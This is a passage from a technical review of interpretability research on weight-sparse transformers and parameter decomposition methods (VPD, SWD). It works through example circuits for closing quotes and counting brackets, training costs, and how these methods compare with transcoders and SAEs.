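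Gao and colleagues report that they couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as an open problem.

### Closing a string

Average circuit size is weak evidence of whether a person can understand any particular circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The simplest, which closes a string with the correct quote mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

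One MLP and one attention head perform the computation. An attention head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each token so far to get a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then averages a third quantity, the value, over those tokens, weighted by their shares.

Two residual channels carry the opening quote, one for double quotes and one for single quotes. In the first MLP, one neuron detects double quotes and another single quotes. Each neuron reads one channel, so together they account for two edges.

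Both neurons write to two further channels, using four more edges. They push channel 985 in the same direction, so it shows that there is a quote of either kind. They push channel 460 in opposite directions, so its sign shows which kind it is. If we call the neurons' activations d and s and ignore the exact weights, the two channels hold

$$\text{quote detector} = d + s, \qquad \text{quote type} = d - s .$$

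A double quote gives 1 and 1, a single quote gives 1 and −1, and any other token gives 0 and 0.

The tenth layer's attention head uses these channels for different purposes. One edge takes the quote detector to the key, and another takes the quote type to the value. The query hardly varies, so it needs no edge. The head therefore looks for a quote and copies its type. With a score of 6 on the opening quote and 0 on nine other tokens, for instance, the quote would receive a share of

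$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 9} \approx 0.98 ,$$

and the head would output about 0.98 for a double quote and −0.98 for a single one. The ninth edge writes this result to channel 83. The sign of that channel then decides which closing quote the model predicts.

Channel 83 also distinguishes between quote types outside the test prompts. On ordinary code, Gao and colleagues found that it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They say they picked this node because its pattern was so clear, and that other nodes are less clear.

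Fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. A constant value therefore keeps about 82% of the query's benefit. Treating the query as constant is good enough for describing the task, but the query evidently does something more on other text.

The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges, 9 of them in the circuit. To say what these parts do in general, someone would also have to explain the other 32. The researchers think this is few enough that someone might have found the circuit by following the weights, without test prompts for the task. Nobody could do this in a dense model, where each neuron has thousands of edges.

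### Counting brackets

The second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. A flat list of numbers needs one. If the numbers are in a list inside another list, the model has to close both.

The model estimates nesting depth by averaging. The opening bracket's embedding writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in the second layer adds them up to detect opening brackets. That layer's attention head has a query of almost zero, so it attends about equally to every token so far, and its output is roughly the fraction of those tokens that are opening brackets. The head writes this fraction to channel 1249 as the depth estimate.

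A head in the fourth layer turns the depth estimate into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and splits its attention between the tokens and a sink, a learned score that belongs to no token. When the depth is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head outputs almost nothing. When the depth is high enough, more of the attention goes to the tokens, and the head writes a signal for "nested list" that makes the model predict two brackets.

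For example, in a 12-token prompt, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.083 and two give 0.167, so a threshold of 0.125 separates flat lists from nested ones. But a nested list that runs to 20 tokens gives only 2/20 = 0.10, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite error in a 14-token prompt, where the average is 2/14 = 0.14, above the threshold.

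Gao and colleagues tested both predictions. When they put a comment with a stray opening bracket above a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they lengthened nested lists, up to about 70 elements, the activation of channel 1249 fell and the model became less likely to give the right answer, eventually getting it wrong. This happened in the full model, not just in the pruned circuit.

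These tests are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size because they involve prompts that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. An explanation that only fitted the original prompts would probably not have predicted which new prompts would fail. This evidence matters because Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), which reproduced the main results in other small models, raises doubts about whether pruned circuits behave like the models they come from.

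Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse training. This is consistent with both kinds of model counting brackets in a similar way. It is weaker evidence that they use the same circuit, since any method that averages over the context would do worse on long lists.

The circuit also needed more cleanup than the first. The third layer writes a signal to channel 1249 that closely follows the second layer's. Gao and colleagues removed the third layer's signal and scaled up the second layer's to compensate. To check that the third layer was mostly redundant, they replaced its signal with a linear function of the second layer's. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the signal without replacing it. They warn that such rescaling could hide superposition if researchers used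 it freely.

The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges. But the channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons left out of the diagram have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without prompts designed for the task.

Their third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string, is only partly understood. One attention head appears to copy the variable's name to the place where the program defines its type. A later head locates that name and retrieves the type. The channels in this circuit have 100 edges. Circuits therefore vary a good deal in how easy they are to read, even for tasks chosen for their simplicity.

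### What single weights do

If an edge is a single weight, we should be able to say what that weight is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this without choosing a task first. They removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed. They then gave the affected tokens to a language model, which wrote short Python functions meant to identify them, such as one that is true when the current token is "import" or "from".

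They scored each function by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only on some tokens. A function passed only if restoring the weight where the function was true undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. The function also had to be true on no more than half of all tokens, which ruled out overly broad descriptions. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its function reliably passed on ten new samples of text.

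By this standard, 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models were interpretable. The rate was 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and training data, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity.

One neuron in the Python model fires on numbers, which suggests a single label such as "digits". The functions described for its nine non-zero input weights are more specific, separating one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

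Still, about 85% to 90% of the non-zero weights failed the test. The true share of explainable weights is probably higher than the test found, because functions of a few neighbouring tokens can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The difference between sparse and dense models may also arise partly because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which leaves less for a function to explain. And as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, a function that correctly predicts when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes.

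### The price

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, according to Gao and colleagues. Current chips still carry out the multiplications by zero, so having many zero weights doesn't save compute.

The graphics processors (GPUs) used to train these models get most of their computing power from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits provide about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip provides about 60 trillion. They are fast because the numbers in a block sit side by side in memory, so the chip can fetch them together and reuse them many times. Keeping only the largest weights leaves the non-zero ones scattered. If 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a block of 128 by 256 weights still contains about 33 non-zero weights, so the chip can hardly ever skip a block.

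The slower circuits can pick out individual weights, and Gao and colleagues found that they are the better choice when fewer than 1% of weights are non-zero. Some GPUs also have a fast mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but it at most doubles the speed. The team doesn't expect new hardware to close the gap completely, because the wiring needed to send each weight separately to the right place takes up space that could be used for arithmetic.

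Training also takes extra computation and memory. Choosing which weights to keep requires gradients for all of them, and calculating these means multiplying two dense matrices. AdamW also stores running averages for every weight, including those set to zero. When the researchers tried to store only the most important averages, training got noticeably worse. Starting from a dense model adds to these demands.

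Better software might recover some of the loss. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU programs that use scattered zeros to run faster and save memory. However, these zeros are in the activations, where a mild L1 penalty made more than 99% of values zero with little effect on performance. This kind of engineering therefore currently helps feature sparsity more than weight sparsity.

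Gao and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to train a leading model this way. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and look for circuit patterns that recur in dense models. This plan depends on sparse and dense models solving problems in similar ways. Their evidence is that sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But some tokens are harder to predict than others by any method, so this is weak evidence that the models' circuits are similar.

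### Bridges to dense models

A more direct way to learn about a dense model is to train a sparse one to work alongside it. Gao and colleagues connect the two with bridges, which translate between their residual activations before every attention layer and every MLP. At each of these points i, an encoder f_i converts the dense model's activations h_i^d into the sparse model's, h_i^s, and a decoder g_i converts them back. One part of the training loss is the translation error,

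$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h_i^{d}),\, h_i^{s}\bigr) + \text{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h_i^{s}),\, h_i^{d}\bigr),$$

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target.

A bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels. Unlike an ordinary SAE's latents, these also have to take part in a computation. To enforce this, the training program runs the dense model up to a bridge, translates its activations and runs the rest of the sparse model on them. It also does the reverse, starting with the sparse model and finishing with the dense one. In both cases, it penalises the sparse model if the final predictions differ from those of the dense model.

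Ideally, any mixture of sparse and dense layers would give the right predictions. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. To reduce computation, the researchers approximated this ideal by training only on mixtures that switch between the models once.

If the two models really correspond, a meaningful change in the sparse one should translate into the same change in the dense one. To test this, Gao and colleagues chose a channel in the sparse model by hand and measured its activation on a prompt, a_now, and on a contrasting prompt, a_other. They then added

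$$s\,(a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{now}})\,v$$

to the dense model's activations at each token. Here v is the direction that the bridge's decoder assigns to the channel, after a correction for scale, and s sets the strength from 0 to 1.

In the first test, the channel represented the type of quote, and the prompt contained a double-quoted string. Moving the channel towards its value for single quotes made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second test, the prompt ended in "return True", so a new line should come next. The channel marked lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Moving it towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

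Both results show that a channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that affects the dense model in the expected way. They don't show that the dense model has the same circuit, because two different circuits could use the same direction. The tests also cover only two channels, both chosen by hand, in a small model. The paper describes this work as preliminary and suggests bridging a sparse model to a larger one on a narrow range of text, such as text that involves deception or refusals, because covering everything the larger model can do would take too much compute.

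### Adding sparsity after training

Two other groups have tried to get sparse connections from existing models instead of training new ones. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains models with up to 7 billion parameters to use far fewer attention connections. About 0.4% of these connections were enough to keep the original loss, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. The method makes attention sparse but not the weights, so polysemantic neurons in the MLPs would remain.

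In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, then trained the remaining non-zero values a little further. For comparison, they used Gao and colleagues' method to train a sparse model from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights, 26.8 million. The losses were almost identical, at 3.44 and 3.45, but the factorised model used 20.6 million tokens and the other used 2.9 billion.

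The saving in training text is smaller if we count the text used to train GPT-2 originally, but for anyone studying an existing model, that training is already done. On two of four tasks, the circuits from both models were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, so the pruning had not found the parts that model depended on.

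This seriously challenges the need to train from scratch, though not yet at the sparsity Gao and colleagues care about most. About a third of the weights were still non-zero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Yan and colleagues had also switched off activation sparsity in the model they trained for comparison.

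## The case for decomposing the weights of a trained model

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, and it produces a different model from the one people use. Another approach keeps the trained model and splits its weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that sparsity should apply to these pieces, so that each input needs only a few of them. They assume that a network contains many separate mechanisms and doesn't use all of them to the same extent on every input. If a network did use them all equally on every input, this approach would have no separable parts to find.

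Even large weights can have no effect on a particular input. Weights contribute nothing if they respond only to a direction orthogonal to the current activations, or if they feed a ReLU neuron whose total input is negative with or without them.

The two-neuron matrix from the first section shows what a good split looks like:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

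The first piece responds only to both neurons rising together, and the second only to one rising as the other falls. If each input contains just one of these patterns, one piece is enough to process it. Splitting the matrix into its two columns also gives pieces that add up to it, but processing any of these inputs would require both.

Parameter decomposition is closest to feature sparsity, but applied to weights instead of activations. It isn't weight sparsity, because neither piece contains a zero, or circuit sparsity, because a piece may affect any number of later pieces. Unlike an SAE's result, its result depends on what later layers do, because it compares the model's final predictions with and without certain pieces.

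The model's own architecture can also implement any combination of the pieces, because each combination is a possible setting of its weights. A transcoder's wider network, by contrast, may compute the same output in a way that the original MLP couldn't.

### From APD to VPD

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. It searches for simple components that sum to the model's weights, with only a few needed for any given input. It selects those few using attributions, which estimate how much each component contributes to the output. Each component can span the whole model and takes up as much memory as the model, so a thousand components need a thousand times the memory.

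Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later the same year, reduces this cost by splitting each weight matrix separately into subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. For a weight matrix of 768 by 3,072, specifying one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix.

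SPD also replaces attributions with ablation. A second network predicts the causal importance of each subcomponent on each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). Training then shrinks the unneeded subcomponents by random amounts and penalises any change in the model's output.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which is essential for superposition. In the pentagon network from the first section, W has two rows and five columns, and each column maps one feature onto its own arrow. W is the sum of five subcomponents, one per column, and an input with one active feature needs only one of them. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, would return two subcomponents, and most inputs would need both.

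Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models, including models with superposition. Earlier work used it to find an induction head in a small transformer trained on a toy induction task. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

Random ablation was too weak a test for language models. Suppose training marks 100 subcomponents as unneeded, but half of them each add 0.1 to some output and the other half each subtract 0.1. Shrinking them all by random amounts typically shifts the output by about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel. Removing only the ones that subtract shifts it by 5. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 version, therefore adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of ablations. Without this search during training, an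 adversary could make the predictions worse than random guesses.

### What VPD minimises

VPD multiplies each subcomponent c by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c ,$$

where g_c is its causal importance on the current token and r_c is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. With the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used, the full loss is

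$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} .$$

The first two terms measure how much the masked model's predictions differ from the original ones. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, the adversary chooses the values of $r_c$ to maximize this difference, and in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}}$ the values are random.

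The third term keeps the number of needed subcomponents low. It sums g_c^p over all subcomponents and averages over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which moves the sum closer to a plain count.

The fourth term discourages subcomponents with several jobs. The number a subcomponent reads can be positive or negative, and the researchers saw cases where the two signs seemed to serve unrelated computations. The third term gives no reason to separate two jobs that never occur together, since each token needs one subcomponent either way. The fourth is

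$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \text{average over tokens of } \sum_c g_c^p \log_2(1 + n_c),$$

where n_c is the sum of g_c^p over the batch, roughly the number of tokens that need subcomponent c. If one subcomponent does two jobs on four tokens each, its total over the batch is 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Two subcomponents with one job each have a total of 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 18.6.

The last term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD treats any remaining difference as another unneeded piece, which the adversary can keep or remove.

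### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. Each token needed 205 on average, about 2% of those in use.

The table shows the model's loss with different sets of subcomponents. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

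| Weights used | Loss (nats) | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model with only its needed subcomponents thus performs as well as it did after 12% of training. This comparison exaggerates the damage, because loss falls very slowly late in training and even an increase of 0.01 corresponds to 18% of the compute. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent SAE gave a loss equivalent to 10% of its training compute, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

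The decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. It processed about 13 billion tokens, based on the paper's training settings, which is a quarter of the number used to train the original model. The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, based on its listed dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Its input also includes the whole text, even later tokens. Its predictions have to pass the ablation tests, but they don't explain why a particular token needs a particular subcomponent.

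### Attention across several heads

The strongest argument for parameter decomposition may be that it works on attention layers the same way it works on MLPs. Transcoders replace only MLPs, and researchers usually study attention one head at a time, even though a computation can be spread over several heads. A VPD subcomponent covers a whole query or key matrix, so it can include weights from every head.

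When one token attends to another, the attention score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents. If the two tokens have activations x and y, the score is

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x)\,(u_c \cdot u_{c'})\,(v_{c'} \cdot y),$$

where c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents. The middle factor is different for each head and also depends on the distance between the tokens. The model's second layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, so 720 pairs account for the scores in all six heads, apart from the small difference between the subcomponents and the original weights.

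One pair of query and key subcomponents makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them. The query subcomponent is needed on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query subcomponent in that layer had no visible effect. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this second pair directs attention to recent boundaries in the text.

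Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", sometimes including an unrelated one in a previous sentence. The small model could actually be using this crude mechanism, so the mistaken links aren't necessarily a fault in the decomposition.

These examples show that some subcomponents can be needed for nearly every token. The sparsity penalty is highest for these subcomponents, but removing one would increase the prediction error by more than it would reduce the penalty.

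If a subcomponent has only one function, changing its output should affect only that function. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they chose this task because it suited the method.

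### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLPs with transcoders, both ordinary and cross-layer. At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whether sparsity was measured by active units per matrix or layer, active units per MLP, or total active parameters.

However, VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. When the transcoders also trained on final predictions, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, although its performance depended less on whether test conditions matched training conditions. The transcoders also trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD trained on about 26 times as many. The results therefore show that weights can be decomposed about as efficiently as activations, but not that decomposing weights is clearly better.

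The researchers also tested whether each subcomponent responds to a coherent set of inputs. They gave a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent or transcoder latent, plus one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents trained on final predictions, as long as the test ignored importances below 0.1.

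Some subcomponents clearly still mix concepts. One in the first layer responds to female names and other text about women, but also to unrelated text, much of it apparently scientific.

### Does it prevent feature splitting?

Bushnaq and colleagues claim that VPD doesn't suffer from feature splitting "either in principle or in practice". Their argument relies on the rule that the model must still work with any combination of unneeded subcomponents.

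Suppose a matrix passes "French" and "law" on unchanged, so the natural subcomponents are F for French and L for law. A text about French law needs both. VPD could try to save one by adding a combined subcomponent C, whose read and write directions both lie halfway between the two concepts. On this text, C alone gives the right output. The pieces must still add up to the original matrix, so the decomposition also needs a piece that cancels C. Marking only C as needed looks like an improvement:

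| Pieces kept on a text about French law | French output | Law output |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 1 | 1 |
| All four pieces | 1 | 1 |
| C, F and L, without the cancelling piece | 2 | 2 |

The adversary can reveal the problem by removing only the cancelling piece, which doubles the output. Removing all the unneeded pieces at once wouldn't reveal it, nor would keeping them all. An SAE's loss has no such test, because it never switches on latents that are inactive on an input.

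To measure splitting, the researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. Each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens. The figure of 9,972 came from a different threshold. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same across the runs. But when the researchers enlarged the transcoders from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, nearly all the extra latents came into use.

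This is a clear difference, and the researchers saw the same pattern in toy models whose true mechanisms they knew. A flat count could also mean that training fails to use the extra subcomponents, as with dead latents in SAEs, but that explanation is less plausible for the toy models. SPD sometimes split mechanisms when the sparsity penalty was too high, but this largely stopped when the researchers prevented masks from going below zero.

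VPD finds a fairly stable number of subcomponents, but the count doesn't show that each concept gets only one. In one study of how the model closes an angle bracket, 14 subcomponents of a single attention output matrix contributed at one position, and eight of them seemed to respond to angle brackets or similar markup. These might perform different functions, or they might be fragments of one mechanism. Counting subcomponents also can't detect absorption.

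The frequency term, however, encourages splitting by rewarding VPD for replacing one common subcomponent with several rarer ones. The ablation test is therefore the main protection against splitting, and it is only as reliable as the adversary's search.

### How much robustness is enough

The decomposition passes this test only when the search is short. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the predictions had moved by 0.83 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. After 80 steps they had moved by 3.8 nats, and after 160 steps by 25. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would be at most 10.8 nats from the original, so the 160-step search found combinations far worse than guessing. Subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded can therefore have a large effect together.

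Bushnaq and colleagues would like a more robust decomposition, but they don't think it should withstand every attack. In a network with superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't use still add a little interference. This is harmless while it mostly cancels, but an adversary could remove all the interference that pushes in one direction, so that the rest no longer cancels. A test that required robustness to every such attack would count nearly every mechanism as needed. To avoid this, the evaluation applies the same masks to a whole batch of texts, which makes the noise in any one text harder to exploit. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest basing the answer on which ablations people would want to perform in practice.

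VPD also has no general measure of simplicity. A rank-one matrix can still be involved in complicated computations when its output passes through hundreds of neurons, and VPD's maps of how subcomponents influence each other don't describe what happens in those neurons. The maps show how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a given prompt, but nobody could use them to calculate the model's output without the model itself. VPD has also not yet been tried on a language model anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

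### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), the factorisation by Yan and colleagues from the previous section, combines this approach with weight sparsity. It replaces a weight matrix W with a product AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads one direction and writes another, like a VPD subcomponent. But SWD limits the number of non-zero weights in these directions, not the number of units needed for each input, and every unit runs on every token.

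To fit the two factors, SWD minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_h \lVert hW - hAB \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A \rVert_0 + \lVert B \rVert_0 \le K ,$$

where h is an activation vector from a small sample of text and K is the budget of non-zero weights. Averaging over real activations puts the accuracy where the model uses it. The solver improves one factor while holding the other fixed, cuts it back to its share of the budget, and then switches.

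To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations. They also ablate the top units to see how much the task depends on them. In GPT-2 small, they replaced one MLP matrix and tested four tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun. SWD's circuits needed fewer connections than those from a transcoder or a variant of VPD to reach the same scores. They found the same pattern in one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B.

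Part of SWD's saving in connections follows from its design. A rank-one piece of this GPT-2 matrix has 3,840 connections if none of its weights are zero, as is normal in VPD. If SWD used 768 units and a budget of half the original weights, each unit would have 1,536 connections on average. SVD, which reproduces the matrix exactly but has dense directions, also needed more connections than SWD, so the advantage comes from the zeros and not just from factorising the matrix. Yan and colleagues report that SWD also needs fewer units, which is better evidence that it isolates the relevant computation.

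The comparison with VPD is also indirect. The original VPD objective didn't reproduce the matrix accurately enough in tests, so the comparison used a modified version that compares the matrix's outputs instead of the model's final predictions. That change removes the link to later layers, which is one of the main arguments for VPD.

SWD's clearest advantage is that it needs little data. It reproduced the GPT-2 matrix well with only a few thousand tokens, while the other methods needed about a million. One version uses no text and fits AB directly to the weights. This version stays closer to the original matrix but predicts text less well when the budget is small.

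Replacing every matrix at once is harder because the errors accumulate. Without the extra training described earlier, the fully factorised GPT-2 had a loss of 3.90, which is 0.46 higher. The extra training changes the remaining weights, so the final circuits belong to a slightly different model.

Yan and colleagues describe their circuits as explanations of particular tasks under a particular procedure. The same matrix can be factorised into different units, depending on the starting point, sample of text or budget. They inspected only six units for meaning, and four seemed to relate to numbers or quantities in a task about comparing numbers.

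## Which objective separates concepts better

Training for feature sparsity causes absorption and some kinds of splitting. Penalising connections might avoid both, since a latent that represents two concepts needs the connections of both. The following calculation illustrates how far this holds. Its numbers are chosen for simplicity and don't describe any trained model.

### An illustration with one parent and ten children

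A penalty on the number of edges in the whole dictionary discourages absorption. Suppose the parent concept is "dog", its children are ten breeds, and the next layer has 11 units, one for dogs of any kind and one for each breed. If every concept has its own latent, each latent connects to one unit, which makes 11 edges. If every breed latent instead absorbs "dog", the dog latent fires only on dogs outside those ten breeds. It still has one edge, but each breed latent needs two, one to its own unit and one to the dog unit, which makes 21 edges.

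The Jacobian penalty used by Farnik and colleagues adds up slopes on one input at a time, so absorption lowers it here for the same reason that the combined "French law" latent did. If the concepts' directions are at right angles, decoder directions have length one, and each unit responds to its own concept with a slope of 1, the slopes on a labrador add up to 2 for separate latents. With absorption, they add up to about 1.41, because the dog latent is off and only the labrador latent contributes.

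This result depends on the assumptions. If the labrador latent's direction could have length √2, both slopes would be 1 and absorption would not lower the penalty. Absorption also leaves the penalty unchanged if the two concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, and raises it at wider angles. Jacobian SAEs also use TopK, which fixes the number of active latents, so another latent switches on when the dog latent switches off. Absorption then lowers the penalty only if the new latent's slopes add up to less than 0.59.

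Training might also never reach the absorbed solution. Suppose the labrador latent takes over a share δ of "dog". As long as δ is below 1, the dog latent still fires on labradors and its slope counts in full, so the total is

$$1 + \frac{1+\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} .$$

This rises from 2 at δ = 0 to almost 2.41 as δ approaches 1, then drops to 1.41 when the dog latent switches off. But the L1 penalty falls with the first small step towards absorption. A Jacobian SAE that starts with separate latents might therefore keep them, even though complete absorption would lower its penalty.

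Counting edges doesn't always favour separate latents either. In the calculation, the next layer's units were fixed, but a Jacobian SAE also learns the output latents. If the output latents have absorbed "dog" in the same way, each input breed latent connects to just one of them.

| Input latents | Output latents | Edges in total | Sum of slopes on a labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 11 | 2 |
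| Absorbed | Separate | 21 | 1.41 |
| Absorbed | Absorbed | 11 | 1 |

The first and last rows have the same edge count, and the last has the lowest Jacobian penalty. Matching absorption on both sides adds edges only when the absorbed features connect to something the SAEs don't learn, such as a part of the model's output that depends on dogs in general.

The calculation also leaves out the edges leading into the latents. If nothing in the previous layer represents "dog" as a whole, a dog latent needs an edge in from each of the ten breeds and one edge out. The ten breed latents each need one edge in and one out, so the total is 31. If the breed latents also write directly to the dog unit, the dog latent is unnecessary and the total is 30.

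The quote circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model has this second form. Its two quote neurons write directly to the channel that marks either kind of quote, and their part of the circuit uses six edges. Adding a neuron for quotes in general would have required seven. So even a strict limit on weights can favour splitting a concept at one point in the network, when its parts arrive separately.

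### Varying activation sparsity in a weight-sparse model

Gao and colleagues limited both the weights and the activations in their models. They held the total number of weights and the number of non-zero weights constant, and varied how many activations each node location could keep. For each setting, they compared the model's loss on Python with the average size of its circuits.

Making activations somewhat sparser improved the trade-off between prediction quality and circuit size. When activations were too sparse, however, other settings gave both better predictions and smaller circuits. This may be because some useful quantities are present on every token. For example, the team found attention channels whose values grow steadily through a text, which lets the model pay more attention to recent tokens. If the limit on active units is too strict, these channels compete for places with units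 for rarer concepts.

The paper also concludes from this comparison that weight sparsity allows more units to be active "without collapsing into polysemantic features". If so, limiting connections would partly achieve the separation of concepts that SAEs achieve by limiting activity. But the comparison measures circuit size and loss, not how many concepts each unit responds to, so the conclusion is an inference.

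More direct evidence comes from the residual stream, where the team set no limit on activations. Residual channels are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a channel is usually near its average and occasionally far from it. A channel that is 1 or −1 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 100, while a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser, so weight sparsity seems to produce some feature sparsity even when training doesn't target it.

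We would expect this if each channel carried fewer concepts, because the sum of many independent signals has a distribution close to a bell curve. But we can't tell from kurtosis whether a channel carries only one concept. If two unrelated concepts, each present on 1% of tokens, share a channel, its kurtosis is about 51, and a single concept present on 2% of tokens gives 50.

Some mixing remains in the circuits for harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. A small amount of superposition among a few nodes may be the best use of a limited number of weights, in which case more training of the same kind wouldn't remove it. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while large SAEs have millions of latents. They also suggest that weight sparsity may need to be combined with other constraints, such as using only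 part of the network on each token.

The team described randomly picked nodes as "somewhat interpretable", which may slightly understate how interpretable the useful nodes are. During training, they made every neuron keep at least four non-zero values so that fewer neurons would die, and they suspect this preserved some neurons with no real function.

Another of their tests is less favourable to weight sparsity. If a node only marks whether a concept is present, two values should be enough. The researchers therefore replaced each node's activation in a pruned circuit with one of two learned values, ℓ or r, depending on whether it was below or above their midpoint, and measured how much worse the circuit did its task. Often it did only a little worse. But for a fixed total number of weights, circuits usually coped better with the replacement when *more* of the weights were non-zero, whereas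 circuits get smaller when fewer are. The results were noisy, but they suggest that small circuits don't necessarily have simple on-off nodes.

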